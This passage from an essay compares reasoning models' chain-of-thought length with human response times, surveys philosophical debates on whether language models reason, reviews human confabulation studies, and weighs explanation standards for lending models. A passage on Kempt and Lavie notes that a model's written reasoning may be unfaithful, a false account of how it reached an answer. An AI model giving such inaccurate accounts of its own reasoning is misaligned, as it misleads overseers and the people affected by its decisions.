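Psychologists have long timed people on each problem to compare steps as well as answers. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and others extended this method to reasoning models in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They recorded people's response times and counted the tokens (words or parts of words) in the models' chains of thought for the same problems. They did not time the models because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the difficulty of the problem, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains.

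The published study covered seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. Within each kind, problems that took people longer also tended to produce longer chains of thought from the models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57, and *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89. The correlation between the averages for the seven kinds was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and the grid puzzles took the most.

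The figure of 0.97 is based on only seven points, so the average of 0.57 is more informative. It means the length of the chain of thought accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times.

Some of that third could arise simply because longer questions take longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of choosing between possible explanations, found that question length correlated with people's response times at 0.67. After the researchers corrected for length, the link between human time and model tokens remained highly significant for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model.

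Hu and Wang found a more specific resemblance in arithmetic. Carrying a digit slows people down when a sum is written in numerals, but has no significant effect when the sum is written in words. The larger of the two models they tested showed the same pattern in its token counts. This is hard to explain if models simply write more when a question looks complicated.

They also tried to change how hard the models worked by setting their effort to low, medium or high. The match with human times stayed nearly the same, which they interpret as a sign that the models learned during training how much effort to spend on each problem. But the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, especially for arithmetic, so the stable match is weak evidence of what would happen if the models did work harder.

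None of this shows that people and models use the same method. Marin Dujmović made this objection in 2026 by comparing them to a bird and a car, which both take longer to cover longer distances even though the car has no wings. In their replies, de Varda and others argued that the match reflects what the problems demand, and left open how each system meets those demands. This claim is much weaker than saying that models think as people do, and the evidence supports it well.

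Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed some of the same data and found a difference that is not visible in the correlations. On any given grid puzzle, people spent roughly a quarter longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, whereas the models wrote more when they failed. Apparently, some people give up early, while the models keep writing without getting any closer to a solution. People's edit records are consistent with giving up early, since they typically made only 16 edits to the grid in the fastest quarter of their failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

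Both patterns are somewhat uncertain. The data don't identify the participants, so part of the human result may come from diligent people who both spend longer and succeed more often. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so we can't tell whether a single model writes more on the attempts it fails. The contrast was also less clear on problems about relations between things, where each model made only five to eight errors.

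Another approach is to look for tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) tested models on six such tasks. On three, including learning to label items when there are exceptions to the rule, writing out the reasoning made models less accurate too. The largest drop was 36.3 percentage points, but this came from comparing two different models, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. On the other three tasks, including a question about tilted glasses of water, the models differed from people.

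In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated collecting evidence from weighing it, and found that longer reasoning greatly improved how models weighed it. This improvement could make models more like people simply because both move closer to the best way of doing the task.

These experiments measure steps only indirectly. Evidence from inside a network is more direct, and it showed that Claude adds numbers using different steps from those taught in schools.

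### Is it reasoning at all?

Some researchers doubt that "reasoning" is the right word for what a language model does. Whether the word fits depends partly on whether it refers to a system's results or to the process that produces them.

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that imitating human reasoning can be a form of reasoning. Reasoning models copy the way a person thinks out loud, use their own text to find mistakes, and try again. If this solves problems or produces new information, Kempt and Lavie see no need to require understanding as well. They point out that children learn much of their reasoning by imitation, and that adults often use shortcuts whose principles they have never understood.

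They concede that such reasoning is fragile, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and that models lack common sense and any contact with the things their words refer to. They therefore consider this reasoning fundamentally different from human reasoning, even when the results are just as good.

Kempt and Lavie's definition of reasoning may be too broad. A chess program also tests lines of play and finds moves that nobody had thought of. They could accept that it reasons, or exclude it because they require a system to use its own "intellectual capacity". If they exclude it, they would have to define that capacity without reintroducing understanding.

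Kempt and Lavie's view also doesn't imply that a chain of thought is faithful. They find little reason to believe the stronger claim that the text current models write expresses a matching process inside the network. They cite a 2024 experiment by Jacob Pfau and others in which a model did just as well when meaningless filler replaced its written reasoning. So a model could reason, in Kempt and Lavie's sense, while writing a false account of how it did so.

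Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that language models do not fit the usual definitions of reasoning, which describe it roughly as thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. A model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. It learns to match patterns in its training data, and nothing in its design forces its output to be logical. Its output looks logical when it does because the training data contained logical patterns.

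Højer proposes that researchers measure how far a model respects logic instead of asking whether it reasons. He suggests two conditions, where κ(· | x) stands for the probabilities the model gives to possible continuations of the text x:

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε, for every rewording t that preserves the logic

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, whenever a rule of logic leads from x to y

A smaller ε means that rewording matters less, and a smaller δ means that the model draws valid conclusions more reliably. If a lender's model refused an applicant whose "debt payments are 48% of income" but approved one for whom "48% of income goes on debt payments", ε would be large. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities could check this without a user study.

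These measures are useful, but the argument behind them is less convincing. A program that proves theorems strictly by the rules also produces each line from the lines before it, so describing a system this way doesn't show that it lacks logic. Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program has checked, so the training favors correct answers as well as text that resembles the training data. And people often fail the first condition. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whom Højer cites, showed that rewording a choice can change what people choose, so if reasoning required perfect consistency, people would seldom reason either.

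Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, discuss inference to the best explanation, which means considering several hypotheses and accepting the one that would best explain the facts. In one of their examples, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilt cup of coffee. A model might suggest that he slipped on the coffee, or that he fainted and dropped it, and judge slipping more plausible. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model has only reproduced the form of such answers from human writing. It has no beliefs about Bob and no way to check what happened. A model will often guess in cases where a person might say that they need more information.

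The paper answers five objections, the most serious being that models sometimes do better than people on reasoning tests. It replies that a model may have seen similar problems in training and may fail if the format changes slightly, which has happened in some studies. But this reply can explain almost any result, because one can always attribute success to patterns in the data and failure to a lack of understanding. It would be testable only if the paper specified how unfamiliar a problem must be before solving it counts as reasoning.

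They also rely heavily on the fact that a model chooses words by probability. This describes the last stage of choosing a word but doesn't explain how the network arrives at the probabilities. In the Dallas example, Claude's network represented Texas before producing "Austin". "It picked a likely word" is therefore an incomplete account of what happened, though the intermediate step doesn't prove that the model understands geography.

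These positions are closer than their titles suggest. On both views, the model's text looks like human reasoning, but the process behind it differs from a person's. They differ over the word "reasoning", which matters little for testing explanations because a tester needs to know whether the model used a particular reason, whatever we call the process.

Floridi and colleagues deny that models have mental states, while Kempt and Lavie treat understanding as optional. Chalmers proposes recording a system's beliefs and goals. None of them offers a test for mental states, but Chalmers's proposal does not need one because its notion of belief does not require a mind.

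### Do people know why they decided?

Comparisons with human reasoning often assume that people can report how they reached a decision. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged this assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, all of them identical. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

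They also described an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows in which participants read about a job applicant. The researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview, and measured how much each detail changed people's judgements of her. The participants then said how much each detail had influenced them. Except for judgements of her intelligence, their answers bore little relation to the measured effects. But the answers closely matched the guesses of other people who had not read the application and were only asked how such details might affect someone.

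Matton and colleagues tested language models with almost the same design, comparing real effects with stated ones. The outsiders' guesses resemble Mayne and colleagues' control, in which another model supplied the explanation. In both cases, the outsiders did nearly as well as those who had made the decision, which suggests that people and models both rely largely on common knowledge of what usually matters to explain their decisions.

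In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and others found that people will explain choices they did not make. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. The researchers found no clear difference in certainty, detail or emotion between explanations of real and swapped choices.

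Critics have since narrowed these conclusions. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that participants in such experiments usually see only one version of the materials, so they can't know how they would have reacted to another. The researchers still count them as wrong if they don't report the difference. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argued that the shoppers may have compared the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair when they saw no difference. In that case, position affected the result only through the order of comparison, and the shoppers were not clearly mistaken when they denied choosing by position.

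The accuracy of people's reports also depends on how researchers ask. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly well what they are attending to during a task, but are less reliable when asked afterwards why they did it. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and others repeated the experiment with faces and had a trained interviewer help some participants recall how they had chosen. These participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% for those without help.

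The experiments with faces also involved choices that hardly mattered. They show that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, but this doesn't mean that their reasons for real choices are usually false. Still, if true and false reasons sound alike, a listener can't tell which they have heard, and this applies to a loan officer's explanation of a refusal too.

### Should machines meet a stricter standard?

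If people often can't explain their own decisions, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines. John Zerilli and others argued in 2019 that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent human decisions are. When people explain a decision, we usually accept an account of what they believed and wanted, without asking what happened in their brains. Zerilli and others think explanations of algorithms should be at the same level, and that rules requiring details of a system's internal workings could be too strict.

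Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022, arguing that we should require more transparency from algorithms than from people in some situations, including some in automated transport.

The lender case supports parts of both views. Zerilli and others seem right about the form of explanations for applicants. An applicant usually needs the same kind of reason whether a person or a system made the decision, and a diagram of the network would not help them. US law follows this principle by requiring the reasons in the letter to be accurate in both cases.

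There is a better case for a double standard in checking explanations, with models checked more thoroughly than people. A lender can run thousands of paired applications through a model, with each pair differing only in the sentence about religion. It can't do this with a loan officer, who would get tired, remember earlier cases and probably realise what the test was for. A lender that can easily test its model therefore has little excuse for not doing so. The stakes are also higher with a model. A lender may use one model for every application, so a single fault can affect all its applicants, while each officer's prejudices affect only the cases they handle.

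However, a stricter standard can do harm if it only keeps machines out. Suppose a lender's model has a slight bias that the lender can measure, while the loan officers who would replace it are more biased in ways that nobody has measured. Banning the model because its explanations are imperfect would leave applicants worse off. A regulator should compare the model with the people who would otherwise decide, and test those people as thoroughly as it can.

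### What resemblance means for explanation

An explanation can be true even if it describes a process that a person wouldn't use. Most people can follow a description of the two routes by which Claude added 36 and 59, though they would never add that way themselves. An explanation that Claude carried the 1 would be more familiar, but that isn't evidence that it's true.

Human-like explanations can make errors harder to notice. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people found such explanations helpful even when they came from a model that did not produce the answer. A lender that chose the explanations that sounded most like a loan officer would be selecting for plausibility, and applicants would have less reason to question the false ones.

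An explanation in human terms can be true of a process that isn't human. On Woodward's account of causes, "we refused the loan because of your debt" means the same thing whether a model or a loan officer made the decision, and it can be true of both even if they think differently. The applicant can therefore take "because" in its ordinary sense, as long as someone has changed the debt and checked that the decision changes too.
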